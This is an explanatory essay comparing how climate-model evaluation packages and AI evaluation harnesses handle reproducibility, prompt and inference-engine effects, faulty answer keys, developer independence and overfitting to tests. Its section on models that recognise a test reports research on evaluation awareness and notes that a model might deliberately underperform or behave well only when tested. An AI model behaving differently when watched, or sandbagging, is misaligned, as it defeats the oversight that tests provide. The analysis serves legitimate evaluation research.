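The table has no row for prompt templates, solvers, tools or sandboxes because the climate packages have nothing like them. A recipe controls only what happens to a simulation after the modelling centre has produced it, whereas a task file also controls what the AI model receives, and so affects the output being tested. The closest equivalent in climate science is the common input data for CMIP's experiments, which ESMValTool users cannot change.

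### Archived output and live tests

Two scientists who disagree about how to measure a rainfall error can apply both methods to the same published simulation. They can also test it against newer observations, all without access to the model or help from the modelling centre.

Saved AI answers allow some of this. If a harness has kept a model's responses to the desert quiz, anyone with the log can correct the filter or use another grader without running the model again. But they would have to run the model to see how it answers a different question, or the same question in different words.

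Live testing also has an advantage, in that a tester with access to an AI model can write a new question and have the answer within hours. By contrast, if a climate centre didn't save hourly rainfall, no package can recover it from monthly averages, and an outside scientist usually can't repeat the simulation. Testers can also change the test as people find new uses for the AI models, or new ways to misuse them.

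The difficulty is getting access to the models. Biderman and colleagues point out that developers have never released some models, such as Google's PaLM, in any form. The only results for these models are the ones their developers publish. Many other models are available through an API, a service that accepts a prompt and returns an answer while the model stays on the developer's computers. This is enough for testing written answers, but often not for scoring by probability.

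Access to token probabilities still varies by provider. According to its documentation, Inspect can request them from OpenAI, xAI's Grok and several services that run open models, but the list does not include Anthropic or Google. Where the option is available, it covers only the tokens the model writes and at most 20 alternatives at each position. If the model writes "no" and "rarely" is not among the alternatives, the tester doesn't learn the probability of "rarely". A tester who can download the model can obtain that probability.

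Testers comparing models from several companies may therefore have to score all of them on written answers, or score some by probability and others on written answers. If they mix the two methods, part of the difference between two models' scores could come from the method.

### Who pays for each run

Running the climate model takes more resources than any other part of climate evaluation. The centre does this once, and everyone who analyses the output afterwards benefits.

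With a harness, every new test requires running the model again. A multiple-choice question can take one call to the model per answer option, although the harness needs fewer calls when an answer is a single token. The GSM8K method with 64 solutions per problem would need 64,000 solutions for a 1,000-problem benchmark, and 640,000 to compare ten models. A flag-finding test may need dozens of calls per challenge, and the model has to process a growing record of its earlier actions.

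Biderman and colleagues note that the cost of running large tests through APIs falls most heavily on independent researchers, whose results would be the most credible. They give no figures, and prices have changed a lot since they wrote. But whatever the price, every group that writes a new AI test has to pay for the model's answers, whereas many groups can use climate packages to analyse the same simulation without running it again.

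Inspect can reuse stored responses when a tester sends the same request again. It can also limit the time, tokens or dollars a model can use on each question. These limits help testers stay within budget, but testers should report them with the results because they can affect whether a model succeeds. For example, a model that needs 40 minutes to find the flag will fail if the limit is 30.

### How prompts and settings affect the result

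The test includes running the model, so the wording of a question is part of the experiment. Biderman and colleagues showed how much this can matter by comparing two versions of the harder part of ARC, a set of multiple-choice science questions. In one version, the prompt contained only the question, and the harness scored the full text of each possible answer. In the other, the prompt also listed the answers beside letters, and the harness scored the letters.

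| Model | Correct, scored by the answer's text | Correct, scored by its letter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 38.0% | 26.6% |
| Falcon-7B | 40.2% | 25.9% |
| Llama-2-7B | 43.5% | 42.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 50.1% | 72.4% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 56.7% | 81.3% |

Guessing would score about 25 per cent, because nearly all the questions have four answers. GPT-NeoX and Falcon score barely above that in the lettered format, while the two Mistral AI models improve by more than 20 points. Mistral-7B leads Llama-2-7B by 6.6 points without letters and by 29.6 with them. On ARC's easier questions, GPT-NeoX falls from 72.4 per cent without letters to 26.5 with them, so it evidently has much of the knowledge but can't use the lettered format.

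All five models date from 2022 or 2023. Newer ones, with more training in following instructions, may be much less sensitive to this change, but other settings matter for them. Many now write out their reasoning before they answer, and Inspect lets users set how much effort a model puts into this, at up to seven levels from "none" to "max". The default depends on the provider and the model, so a tester who leaves the setting alone may unknowingly compare one model at medium effort with another at high effort.

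When the people who train models agree on a procedure for prompting, EleutherAI's harness uses it as the standard, even if the benchmark was published with a different one. One reason is that some developers publish scores for models nobody else can run, and the only way to make a fair comparison with those scores is to copy the developer's method.

A live service may also involve more than one model. Safety filters on Anthropic's API can refuse a request, and Inspect has an option to send refused requests to a list of fallback models. This may be sensible for a tester measuring the whole service's performance. But if the results appear under only the first model's name, readers will credit it with answers it didn't give. Inspect can also treat each refusal as an error, so that a test with many refusals isn't mistaken for a test of what the model knows.

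### Models that recognise a test

A climate simulation is complete before anyone runs a diagnostic on it, so the climate model can't detect the comparison and behave differently, though people can tune the model with a particular comparison in mind. A language model receives the test as its input and may be able to recognize it, because test prompts often contain things that people rarely send a chatbot, such as a question with four lettered answers and two solved examples, or a statement that the model is playing a game to find a hidden flag.

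In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham, Edkins and colleagues asked models to judge whether each of 1,000 prompts and transcripts, drawn from 61 datasets, came from a test or from real use. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model, scored 0.83 on a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Given a random example of each, it would rate the test as more likely to be a test about 83 per cent of the time. The human comparison group scored 0.92. Both models and people found tests easier to recognise in transcripts of an agent carrying out a task than in chats.

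These figures come from models available in the first half of 2025, so they may understate what current models can do. They also measure only whether a model can recognise a test when asked. A model may not consider whether it is being tested unless someone asks, and if it does, it may not act differently.

After a run, testers can use Inspect Scout, a separate package that works with Inspect, to have another model read the transcripts and flag any in which the tested model appears to realise that it is in a test. This works only if the tested model leaves some trace in its text, so a transcript without one doesn't prove that the model took the situation to be real.

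A model's ability to recognise a test is a more serious problem when the test measures conduct than when it measures knowledge. A model that recognises a chemistry quiz still has to know the chemistry to do well, although it could deliberately do badly. A conduct test might check whether a model will help with a crime or ignore its instructions when it has the chance. A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test could pass every time, even if the harness recorded each answer correctly.

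## What it means for an evaluation to be reproducible

Reproducing an evaluation can mean rerunning it, reimplementing it or testing whether its conclusion is robust, and only the last provides much evidence about which model is better. Suppose a team reports that one climate model simulates rainfall with a smaller error than another. A colleague who reruns the team's code on the same files gets the same error for each model. Someone who reimplements the test by writing a new program from the published description also gets those errors. A third person tests robustness by using a different rainfall product, or other runs of the two models, and still finds the same model ahead.

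### Running the same code on the same data

A scientist needs the code, the data and the code's software dependencies to rerun an evaluation. ESMValTool's recipes and provenance records identify the code and data. The dependencies cause problems because the libraries keep changing.

A container solves most of this problem by packaging a program with the libraries and settings it needs, so that the program runs the same way on different computers and later library releases don't affect it. Hoffman and colleagues recommend containers made with Docker, a widely used tool, for running the REF as a public service. On a smaller computer, scientists can use a Conda environment, which installs chosen versions of the libraries without packaging the rest of the system.

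The container doesn't include the simulations, which are far too large. A reader of an IPCC report also has to find out which files went into a figure, but a caption has no room to cite 238 simulations individually. For the next report, an IPCC task group on data wants every figure caption to cite a Complex Citation Object, a single reference that leads to all the datasets behind the figure, including parts of datasets. Every file in the ESGF archive already has its own permanent identifier, so a citation can distinguish a corrected file from the one it replaced. The REF's developers are leading work on a template that shows the report's authors what to record.

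Two REF diagnostics, including the one for sea ice loss per degree of warming, rely on reference files that their developers prepared in advance and stored inside the package. The REF credits the original datasets but doesn't require them to be in the archive, so a reader can repeat the comparison more easily than the preparation of the reference files.

Exact reruns are harder with language models, which usually choose each token partly at random. Greedy decoding removes this randomness by always choosing the most probable token. Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026), in *The Silent Hyperparameter*, used it to run five open models on four benchmarks, twelve times each, with several inference engines (the software that loads a model and calculates its output). Excluding one test of short factual answers, most combinations of model and engine gave exactly the same score all twelve times. The largest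 exception was Qwen3 Thinking 30B, which scored 69.28 per cent, plus or minus 2.56, on a set of science questions with the engine vLLM.

A careful tester can usually repeat a score given the same model files, engine, hardware and settings, but other people often can't because they don't know which engine was used. Pape and colleagues searched 35,000 machine learning papers and found that few named the engine. They also counted 200 engines in use or on offer in January 2026. Of these, 44 had gone six months without a change to their main code, so even a tester who knows the engine may have to get unmaintained software working. If a model is available only through an API, the provider chooses the engine and can change it without notice.

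### Writing the test a second time

The Open LLM Leaderboard was a public ranking of open language models run by Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In 2023, its users noticed that Meta's LLaMA models scored much lower on MMLU there than in Meta's own paper. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* compared three programs for running MMLU: the benchmark creators' own, HELM's, and EleutherAI's harness as of January 2023. All three used the same questions, each preceded by five solved examples.

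| Model | Creators' program | HELM | EleutherAI's harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 63.6% | 63.7% | 48.8% |
| LLaMA-30B | 58.4% | 58.3% | 45.7% |
| Falcon-40B | 55.8% | 57.1% | 52.7% |
| LLaMA-7B | 35.1% | 33.9% | 34.2% |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 26.2% | 25.6% | 33.3% |

LLaMA-65B scored 7.8 points higher than Falcon-40B with the test creators' program but 3.9 points lower with the harness. GPT-NeoX-20B gained 7 points with the harness, so the harness wasn't simply a harder version of the test.

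The prompts were nearly identical. The harness omitted the opening line naming the subject and added the word "Choices" before the four options, while HELM's prompt had an extra space. The scoring differed more. The creators' program compared the probabilities of the letters A, B, C and D and took the highest. HELM took the model's most probable token, whatever it was, so a model that gave "Zygote" a higher probability than any of the four letters got no credit. The harness compared the probabilities of the complete answers, including both the letter and the full text.

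Hugging Face didn't measure the effects of prompts and scoring separately. But HELM and the creators' program gave the LLaMA models similar scores despite small differences in their prompts, so scoring complete answers is the more likely cause of the 15-point gap.

Because all three programs were open, Hugging Face could trace the disagreement to particular lines of text and code. It published the exact version of each program, and contributors to EleutherAI's harness rewrote its MMLU test to match the original. But open code had not prevented three different tests from sharing a name, and for a while the leaderboard's readers had compared the results as if they were equivalent. The confusion continued. A year later, Stanford CRFM's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024) criticized developers for reporting MMLU scores obtained with non-standard prompts, citing Google's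 announcement of Gemini as an example.

### The same model in a different engine

Two testers can use the same harness, prompts and scoring rule and still get different scores if they run the model with different inference engines. The *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025), which covers a family of multilingual models, reports that some models scored about 30 to 40 on the translation benchmark FLORES-200 when the harness ran them with the Transformers library, but only about 10 to 20 with vLLM. The scores are in BLEU, which rates a translation from 0 to 100 by how many words and short phrases it shares with a human one. The Salamandra team used Transformers, even though vLLM was faster.

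Pape and colleagues examined the problem more systematically by changing only the engine and keeping the model's weights, the prompts and the hardware the same. The largest gap was on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, where DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 7B scored 78.5 per cent with Transformers and 61.9 per cent with Ollama, an engine popular for running models on personal computers. The same model's vulnerability to prompts designed to defeat its safety training varied by 8.9 percentage points between engines.

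They traced such differences to default settings and rounding. Some engines adjust the token probabilities by default before choosing a token, which a tester can correct after finding the setting. Rounding matters because engines gain speed partly by organising their arithmetic differently. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order of additions can affect the result. In ordinary double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6.

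Climate packages have rounding errors too, but a difference in the sixteenth digit of an average temperature disappears when the package prints the result. A language model has to pick one token at a time, so when two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny difference can decide which one it picks, and everything it writes afterwards depends on that choice. This can happen at many points in a long chain of reasoning.

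The difference between two scores can also understate how many answers changed. With the DeepSeek model, Ollama and Transformers gave different answers to 27 per cent of the GSM8K questions, but their scores differed by 16.6 points because some of the changes cancelled out or replaced one wrong answer with another.

Rankings changed less than scores. In 19 of 20 combinations of engine and benchmark, the five models ranked in the same order as with Transformers. The exception was on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions, where Qwen3 4B went from five more correct answers than the DeepSeek model to one fewer. However, most of the models in this experiment were far apart in ability, whereas developers often announce new models with leads of only a point or two.

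A team that has checked an engine on one model can't assume it is safe for the next. In *What We Observe as LLM Behavior Can Be a Side-effect of Inference Backend*, Masoudian, Elchafei and colleagues (2026) tested three models with about a billion parameters each. With greedy decoding, vLLM gave almost the same scores as Transformers for two of them, but differed significantly on 10 of 11 measures for the third. Another tool, LangChain, used the same engine and weights as Transformers and differed only in how it handled prompts, but it shifted one Llama model's scores by an average of about 5 points. When every tool was left on its default settings, the choice of tool explained roughly 39 per cent of the variation in scores. Random sampling and differences in the defaults explained the rest, and testers can avoid both by fixing and publishing their settings.

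Climate scientists have less evidence of what happens when two teams program the same test. ESMValTool's two versions gave identical results for a typical recipe, but the same project wrote both. The formula in the R package amber matches published ILAMB results, but that confirms only the weighting of the scores, the easiest part, and not the regridding and averaging that produced them. The REF doesn't provide this evidence either, because it assigns each diagnostic to a single package. To test a diagnostic properly, two teams would have to program it from the same written definition without looking at each other's code. Any difference in their results would come from an error or from a choice the definition left open.

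### Reference data that disagree

Publishing the code makes a conclusion much easier to check, but it can't establish that the conclusion is robust. Shared code can make a conclusion look stronger than it is. If twenty papers use the same package and reference dataset, they will report the same rainfall error for a model even if the reference is wrong.

Suppose one reference dataset puts a region's average rainfall at 4.0 millimetres a day and another puts it at 4.6. A model that simulates 4.1 is more accurate than one that simulates 4.5 when judged against the first dataset, but less accurate when judged against the second. Rerunning the evaluation with either dataset will produce the same ranking as before.

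Differences like this arise at each stage of making a dataset. Beadling and colleagues list instrument faults, changes of instrument, the algorithms that turn raw readings into temperature or rainfall, and the methods for filling gaps. Gaps are more common in some places and seasons, because satellites have difficulty telling snow and ice from clouds near the poles and research ships collect most of their ocean measurements in summer. A dataset may therefore be least reliable where and when models also struggle.

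Even converting weather station readings to a grid can make a sound model look worse than it is. The gridded averages often vary less than the original readings, especially at the extremes, so a model with realistic downpours may appear to exaggerate them.

Beadling and colleagues recommend comparing models with several reference datasets and checking whether those datasets are independent. Two rainfall products that use many of the same gauges share those gauges' faults, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. They also want data providers to publish versions with and without filled gaps, so analysts can see how much of a model's error depends on the filling.

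So far, only a minority of the REF's diagnostics take account of the uncertainty of the observations, through a standard error or an upper and lower limit. Hoffman and colleagues have defined a label for data files that shows whether uncertainty information is available. Many older files lack the label, and the REF treats them as having none. A single line on the dashboard therefore doesn't mean that the measurement is exact.

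### When one run differs from another

A conclusion about a climate model may also depend on which of the model's runs the package tested, because of internal variability, the chaotic variation that a climate produces by itself. This variability is especially large for air pressure and winds. Hoffman and colleagues write that past assessments of model performance have seldom measured its effect on the results.

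One REF example concerns the annular modes, two patterns of air pressure that describe the strength of the westerly winds circling each pole. The REF takes the observed pattern from a reanalysis of the twentieth century and applies PMP's common basis function method to each simulation. It then maps how the simulated pressure at each place rises and falls with the pattern, and calculates the root mean square error between this map and the observed one. The resulting plot shows each historical run of each CMIP6 model as a separate point. A box covers the middle half of the errors, and lines extend from it to cover all but the most unusual runs.

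The spread of the points shows that no single number describes how well the models as a group simulate the annular modes. Because the box pools runs from many models, the spread combines differences between models with internal variability, which appears as differences between runs of the same model. An analyst has to group the points by model to separate the two.

In a hypothetical example, three runs of Model A have errors of 0.8, 1.0 and 1.2, and three runs of Model B have errors of 0.9, 1.1 and 1.3. Model A has the lower average error, but if each centre had published only one run, Model B would have the lower error in three of the nine possible comparisons. Actual runs of CESM2 vary even more than this on PMP's test of the Madden–Julian Oscillation.

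Some conclusions are less sensitive to the choice of run. Hoffman and colleagues report that models simulate the northern annular mode worse in winter, spring and autumn than in summer, when the ring of strong winds around the Arctic disappears. They base this on many runs from different models, so a chance fluctuation in one run is unlikely to explain it, but the result still depends on a single reanalysis.

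### One AI model under two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of two-dimensional puzzle games that come without instructions. The player must work out the rules and the goal by trial and error, and the score compares the number of moves an AI model needs with the number people need. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent with one harness and 99.9 per cent with another on the same set of games, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. ARC Prize, the foundation behind the benchmark, obtained both scores itself.

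The harnesses differ in what they keep for the model from one move to the next. Models like GPT-6 Astra produce private reasoning before they act. The foundation's Standard harness keeps only the notes the model writes. The Provider Adapter harness also keeps the private reasoning, in a form the testers can't read, and replaces the record with a shorter version when it gets too long, a process called compaction.

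The two headline figures also come from different settings for reasoning effort, as ARC Prize's full results show:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

At the highest reasoning effort, the choice of harness changes the score by 35.9 points. Reasoning effort also matters a great deal in these games with the Standard harness but hardly matters with the other, so someone who saw only the Standard results would overestimate its general importance.

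OpenAI had argued for such a change two months earlier in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). It reported that the official harness discarded the reasoning of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, after every move, and dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. The model had to work out each game again at every turn. With its reasoning preserved and compaction switched on, its score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent. OpenAI stood to gain from the higher figure, but its explanation is specific enough to check, and ARC Prize's later results for GPT-6 Astra are consistent with it.

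ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models from different companies under the same conditions, and the Provider Adapter to measure what a model can do with the memory features its developer designed for it, so neither harness is the single correct one. It now labels and publishes both results, but the labels came too late for some early coverage. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* explains that many reports, including TNW's own, compared GPT-6 Astra's 99.9 per cent with the Provider Adapter to GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 per cent with the Standard harness. The fair comparison uses Astra's Standard harness score of 62.7 per cent. Astra still leads the older model by a wide margin, but the claim that it has nearly mastered the benchmark holds only with the Provider Adapter.

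### Answer keys with mistakes in them

A faulty answer key, like a faulty reference dataset, causes the same error in every rerun. SWE-bench Verified, a popular test of programming ability, shows how common such faults can be. OpenAI released it in 2024 with 500 tasks taken from real open-source projects. In each task, the model receives a description of a problem and has to change the project's code to fix it. Hidden tests, which serve as the answer key, then check whether the change works.

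Three engineers had checked each task in SWE-bench Verified before its release. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, February 2026) reports a second check, covering 138 tasks that OpenAI's model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4 per cent). In one, the hidden tests require a function called `get_annotation`, a name that does not appear in the task description, so a model that solves the problem but chooses another name fails.

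The 59.4 per cent doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI audited only tasks that a model kept failing. The 82 faulty tasks it found are about 16 per cent of the full 500, which is a minimum. An audit of failures will also miss the opposite fault, a test so lax that a wrong solution passes.

If no model could pass those 82 tasks, the highest possible score would be about 84 per cent. The best published score at the time was 80.9, which would leave only about three points for measuring improvement. Yet GPT-5.2 had passed 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. On one of them, the hidden tests required a parameter that wasn't in the task description, and the model's written reasoning showed that it had recalled the parameter from the software's release notes. OpenAI also got models from three companies, including its own, to reproduce details of some tasks or their solutions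 from memory. A pass on such a task may show only that the answer was in the model's training data.

OpenAI advised developers to switch to SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark with longer tasks, but withdrew the advice in July. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit of the benchmark's 731 public tasks. AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, judged 200 of them broken, and human engineers judged 249 broken. OpenAI estimates that about 30 per cent are broken. This time the audit also found lax tests, which the engineers named as the most common problem in 9.4 per cent of all the tasks, compared with 4.1 per cent for the agents.

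The best models were passing 80.3 per cent of SWE-bench Pro tasks by then. If 30 per cent of the tasks are broken, a model with that score must have passed at least a third of the broken ones, even if it solved every sound task. Some of those passes may come from lax tests and others from lucky guesses or memory, and readers can't distinguish these causes from the score alone.

Someone outside OpenAI seems to have reached a similar result, which matters because an AI developer has an obvious motive to blame the test when its models fail. The LessWrong post *swe bench pro is even worse* describes an audit that puts the share of unsolvable tasks at 15 to 24 per cent. This lower figure doesn't necessarily contradict OpenAI's, because it leaves out tests that let wrong solutions pass.

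## Whether the tests are independent of the developers

A climate modelling centre has a motive to choose tests that its model passes, much as an AI developer has a motive to blame tests that its models fail. Shared packages are supposed to stop a centre from choosing its own tests and shaping its result, because the code is public, anyone can run it on published simulations, and the reference data come from satellite teams, weather services and other outside groups.

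*Recommendations for Comprehensive and Independent Evaluation of Machine Learning-Based Earth System Models* (Ullrich, Barnes and colleagues, 2024) proposes a common set of tests for climate models that learn from data, so that developers can't report only the metrics that make their model look good. It also proposes that an independent organisation check and collate the results.

The argument is sound but incomplete, because it leaves out who writes the tests and what a centre can do before it publishes. The part about the reference data is also weaker now that some newer climate models use machine learning and are trained on the datasets that scientists later use to evaluate them.

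### People who work on both models and tests

The group that develops PMP is based at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. According to Undark's *Earth Models Can Predict the Planet’s Future, But Not Their Own*, the laboratory also leads the development of E3SM, the US Department of Energy's climate model. PMP therefore compares E3SM with other climate models using code written at the laboratory that leads E3SM's development.

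ILAMB has a similar overlap. David Lawrence heads the Community Earth System Model (CESM) at the National Center for Atmospheric Research and helped to design ILAMB's scoring. He was one of the three scientists who proposed replacing the rule that favoured the tropics. The new rule made a large error in CESM2's photosynthesis easier to see. Someone trying to protect CESM2 would have kept the old rule, though this is only one case.

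PMP's code is public, so anyone could find a line that treated E3SM differently from other models. A choice of years or reference dataset that happens to suit E3SM would be harder to detect, because it would apply to every model and look reasonable. An outsider would have to repeat the analysis with other choices, and few people have a reason to do so.

Mixed authorship can also discourage bias towards one centre's model. The REF brought together the teams behind several packages under an independent leader, and people from many institutions took part. If a rule favoured one centre's model, staff at the other centres would probably object. They have less reason to object to a rule that is lenient to all models. The centres are also the REF's most important customers. Hoffman and colleagues report that for the CMIP Panel, which oversees the project, a tool that supports the centres' activities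 was "the most important factor".

Keeping model developers out altogether would have a cost, since they often know best where models go wrong.

### Testing before publication

A centre can run the REF on its own computers before it submits anything. Hoffman and colleagues encourage centres to do this to find weaknesses, make improvements and compare successive versions of a model. The REF can also evaluate output that breaks CMIP's naming rules, so a centre can test versions it never intends to publish.

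ICONEval was built for this stage. It runs many ESMValTool recipes in parallel on output from ICON, a climate model developed mainly in Germany, and gathers the results on a web page. Some of its checks flag values outside the observed range, others test whether the output obeys physical rules such as conservation of mass, and the rest compare the simulated climate with observations.

*From stable online coupling to decade-long climate simulations* (2026) shows how closely testing can follow tuning. The researchers replaced ICON's formulas for cloud microphysics (the growth of droplets and ice crystals into rain and snow) with a machine-learned version. They tuned the two versions of the model separately, and one convection constant ended up at 0.00021 per metre with the original formulas and 0.00010 with the machine-learned version. They then simulated 1979 to 1988 with each version and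 used ESMValTool to compare the results with reference datasets similar to ICONEval's.

Checking a model before release is good practice, but it changes the meaning of the published result, because outsiders see only the version the centre kept, not the ones it rejected after looking at the same metrics. ILAMB, for example, has informed the development of the land components of both E3SM and CESM, so a good ILAMB score for either model is partly a sign that its developers used ILAMB well.

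A centre could also improve a result without changing its model. CMIP7 requires only one historical run, and runs of the same model can give very different results, as CESM2's do on PMP's test of the Madden–Julian Oscillation. A centre with several runs could submit only the one closest to the observations. The centre behind CESM2 evidently didn't do this, since several of its runs were available to PMP. But an outsider who sees only one run can't tell how the centre chose it.

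### Can a centre tune its model to the tests?

Hoffman and colleagues accept that modellers could in theory "overtune" a model to do well on a small set of diagnostics, but say this would be of little practical use. The reference datasets disagree, and the REF has so many diagnostics and metrics that, in their view, a model constrained by physics could not be optimised for them. Ullrich and colleagues make nearly the same argument about "metric hacking", provided that developers have to show every metric. They add that if the metrics are well defined, a model optimised for all of them would be more consistent with physics.

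An invented example shows why the reply has force. Suppose a model has one adjustable constant, *c*. Its cloud error is *c* − 1 and its rainfall error is *c* − 3, so no value of *c* removes both:

| Value of *c* | Size of cloud error | Size of rainfall error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 0 |

A real climate model has more constants than this, but PMP alone calculates hundreds of statistics, so improving some of them tends to make others worse.

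The same table shows that the reply fails if the centre knows that most readers will look only at clouds, because it can then set *c* to 1 and appear to have a perfect model. The protection depends on people reading all the diagnostics, so a report that reproduces only three of them removes most of it. A centre would also benefit from a small gain on a few well-known diagnostics, without optimising the rest.

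Other climate scientists take the risk more seriously. Watson-Parris, Tobin and colleagues write in *ClimateBench v2.0* (2026) that physical models contain many relationships fitted to limited observations, and that the danger of overfitting these models to today's climate has grown as they have become more complex.

The reply is even weaker for a learned model. Suppose the model in the example had a second constant that affected only rainfall. Its developers could set *c* to 1 to remove the cloud error, then use the second constant to remove the rainfall error. A neural network has a vast number of adjustable values, and training changes them to reduce the error against data. It still couldn't match every reference dataset perfectly, because the datasets disagree, but it would largely avoid the compromises that a traditional model has to make because it has too few constants. Hoffman and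 colleagues limit their claim to physics-constrained models, so it doesn't cover learned ones.

### Climate models that learn from the reference data

A traditional climate model calculates the next state of the atmosphere from physical equations, while a machine-learning model learns from decades of past data how the atmosphere tends to change over the next few hours. To simulate years, the machine-learning model uses each output as the next starting point and repeats the step thousands of times. This takes much less computing power than solving the equations on a supercomputer.

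ACE2, from the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence (Ai2), learns all of this from data. Google's NeuralGCM is a hybrid that uses physical equations for the large-scale flow of air and a neural network for smaller processes such as clouds.

In *A PMP-inspired Evaluation Framework for Assessing Deep-Learning Earth System Models* (2026), Pallotta, Duan and colleagues tested ACE2 and three versions of NeuralGCM in the same way as CMIP6 models. All six list Lawrence Livermore as their affiliation for the study, so in this case the evaluators had not built the learned models. They downloaded the models, ran the simulations themselves, and converted the output to a CMIP-like format that PMP could read.

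The team ran the models as in AMIP, with observed sea surface temperatures and sea ice, and made ten runs each of ACE2 and the original NeuralGCM. They compared average climates over 1981 to 2013, using the ERA5 reanalysis as the reference for temperature and wind. ACE2 had been trained on ERA5 from 1940 to 2020, so its training data included the reference dataset for every year in the comparison.

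ACE2 did well on all the variables in the portrait plot, and the original NeuralGCM was generally better than the median model. Pallotta and colleagues note that the learned models performed best on variables that were directly available or explicitly rewarded in training. One would expect this if the overlap helped.

It can't be the whole explanation, though. The models had to generate decades of weather from their own earlier output, with sea temperatures taken from a different dataset, rather than look up the ERA5 map for each month. ACE2 also did well on rainfall when compared with GPCP, a separate product that combines satellite and gauge measurements. GPCP is a fairer test, but it covers the same years, so it doesn't test the models on a new climate.

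The two newer versions of NeuralGCM had learned from satellite rainfall data as well as ERA5, and they still simulated rainfall poorly. One calculates precipitation minus evaporation, and the other calculates precipitation directly:

| | Observed | ACE2 | NeuralGCM-evap | NeuralGCM-precip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error in average annual rainfall (mm/day) | 0 | 0.80 | 2.60 | not given |
| Correlation with observed rainfall map | 1 | 0.93 | 0.63 | not given |
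| Eastward to westward power, Madden–Julian Oscillation, November–April | 2.49 | 2.05 | about 2.5 | 3.52 |
| Spatial contrast in annual rainfall variability, relative to observed | 1 | 1.56 | 1.38 | 1.17 |
| Correlation with observed map of that variability | 1 | 0.84 | 0.11 | 0.24 |

Someone who saw only the fourth row would choose NeuralGCM-precip, which has the most realistic contrast but puts the variability in the wrong places. ACE2 places the variability correctly, but it exaggerates the contrast and produces too much rain along the main tropical rain bands.

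Some simulations never finished. Only three NeuralGCM-evap runs and no NeuralGCM-precip runs were usable when the team required runs to last until the end of 2014. The results for NeuralGCM-precip therefore come from shorter periods, and a metric calculated from the years a run completed can't show that the model later broke down.

An independent tester can also make a model look worse than it is. ACE2 reports temperature on its own nine levels, so the team had to estimate the values at standard pressures. Their first attempt created false errors about 1.5 kilometres above sea level, partly because it included places where that level lies underground. They found the problem and removed those values. Neither ACE2 nor NeuralGCM provides sea-level pressure, so the team calculated it from other output and trained a neural network to help. Any score for sea-level pressure therefore depends partly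 on the team's work. Their text also contradicts itself by describing ACE2's spring temperatures at the 1.5-kilometre level as both very close to ERA5 and near the weaker end of the CMIP6 range.

Pallotta and colleagues say they did not design a strict test of conditions outside the training data. They cite a 2025 study that came closer, in which Zhang and Merlis warmed the sea surface uniformly in ACE2, NeuralGCM and a model from NVIDIA. The models reproduced some of the expected responses, including parts of the rainfall response, but performed poorly once conditions went beyond their training data, a weakness that good results for 1981 to 2013 couldn't have revealed.

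Artificial worlds can also expose memorised features. Ullrich and colleagues gave SFNO, a learned weather model, an atmosphere in which conditions were the same along each line of latitude. Patterns matching Earth's mountains and coastlines soon appeared in the simulated weather. SFNO had been trained only on the real Earth, and its users couldn't remove the geography it had learned. The simulation remained stable and otherwise behaved much as expected, so SFNO had evidently learned some atmospheric physics as well as memorising geography.

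### How ClimateBench keeps test data out of training

ClimateBench 2.0 is meant to test physical, hybrid and fully learned models on equal terms. Watson-Parris and colleagues reserve all observations from 2015 onwards for testing, because CMIP6's historical simulations end in 2014 and developers built and tuned the CMIP6 models against earlier observations. Nearly a third of all warming to date has happened since 2014, so the reserved observations can test whether a model responds correctly to rising greenhouse gases.

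Developers of learned models must end their training data, including any reanalysis, at 2014. The version of ACE2 that the Livermore team tested would break this rule because its training data run to 2020. Developers also may not use certain reconstructions of ancient climates or simulations of the future from three existing climate models.

Those simulations provide a test with a known answer. A learned model trains on a climate model's simulation of the past, then has to predict that climate model's simulation of the future. The three climate models eventually warm by about 2.3 to 5.2 degrees when carbon dioxide doubles, so a learned model is unlikely to get all three right by luck. Only the test on CESM2, the most sensitive of the three, is compulsory.

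To take account of chance, each entry needs at least three runs for most experiments. The main score is

$$\text{CRPS} = D - \frac{G}{2}$$

where CRPS stands for continuous ranked probability score, *D* is the average distance between the runs and the observation, and *G* is the average distance between one run and another. A lower score is better.

Suppose the observed warming is 0.8 degrees and three runs give 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. The average distance from the observation is about 0.167 and half the average distance between runs is about 0.133, so the score is the difference, 0.033. Three identical runs of 0.7 have the same average but would score 0.1, because they show no chance variation to subtract. ClimateBench divides the score by that of the median CMIP6 model and subtracts the result from 1, so the median model gets 0 and a perfect one gets 1. If the median model scored 0.05, the first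 set of runs would get a skill of 0.33.

The example results cover only CMIP6 models. For global temperature since 2015, the models' skill scores range from −2.6 to 0.7. CanESM5 and UKESM1-0-LL are among those that warmed too fast. A simple method that scales a fixed pattern of warming scored about 0.3 to 0.4 on surface temperatures, better than the median climate model. Every model tested simulated only about half the observed increase in the energy imbalance at the top of the atmosphere. Some errors may come from outdated inputs, which omit the 2020 cut in the sulphur content of ship fuel.

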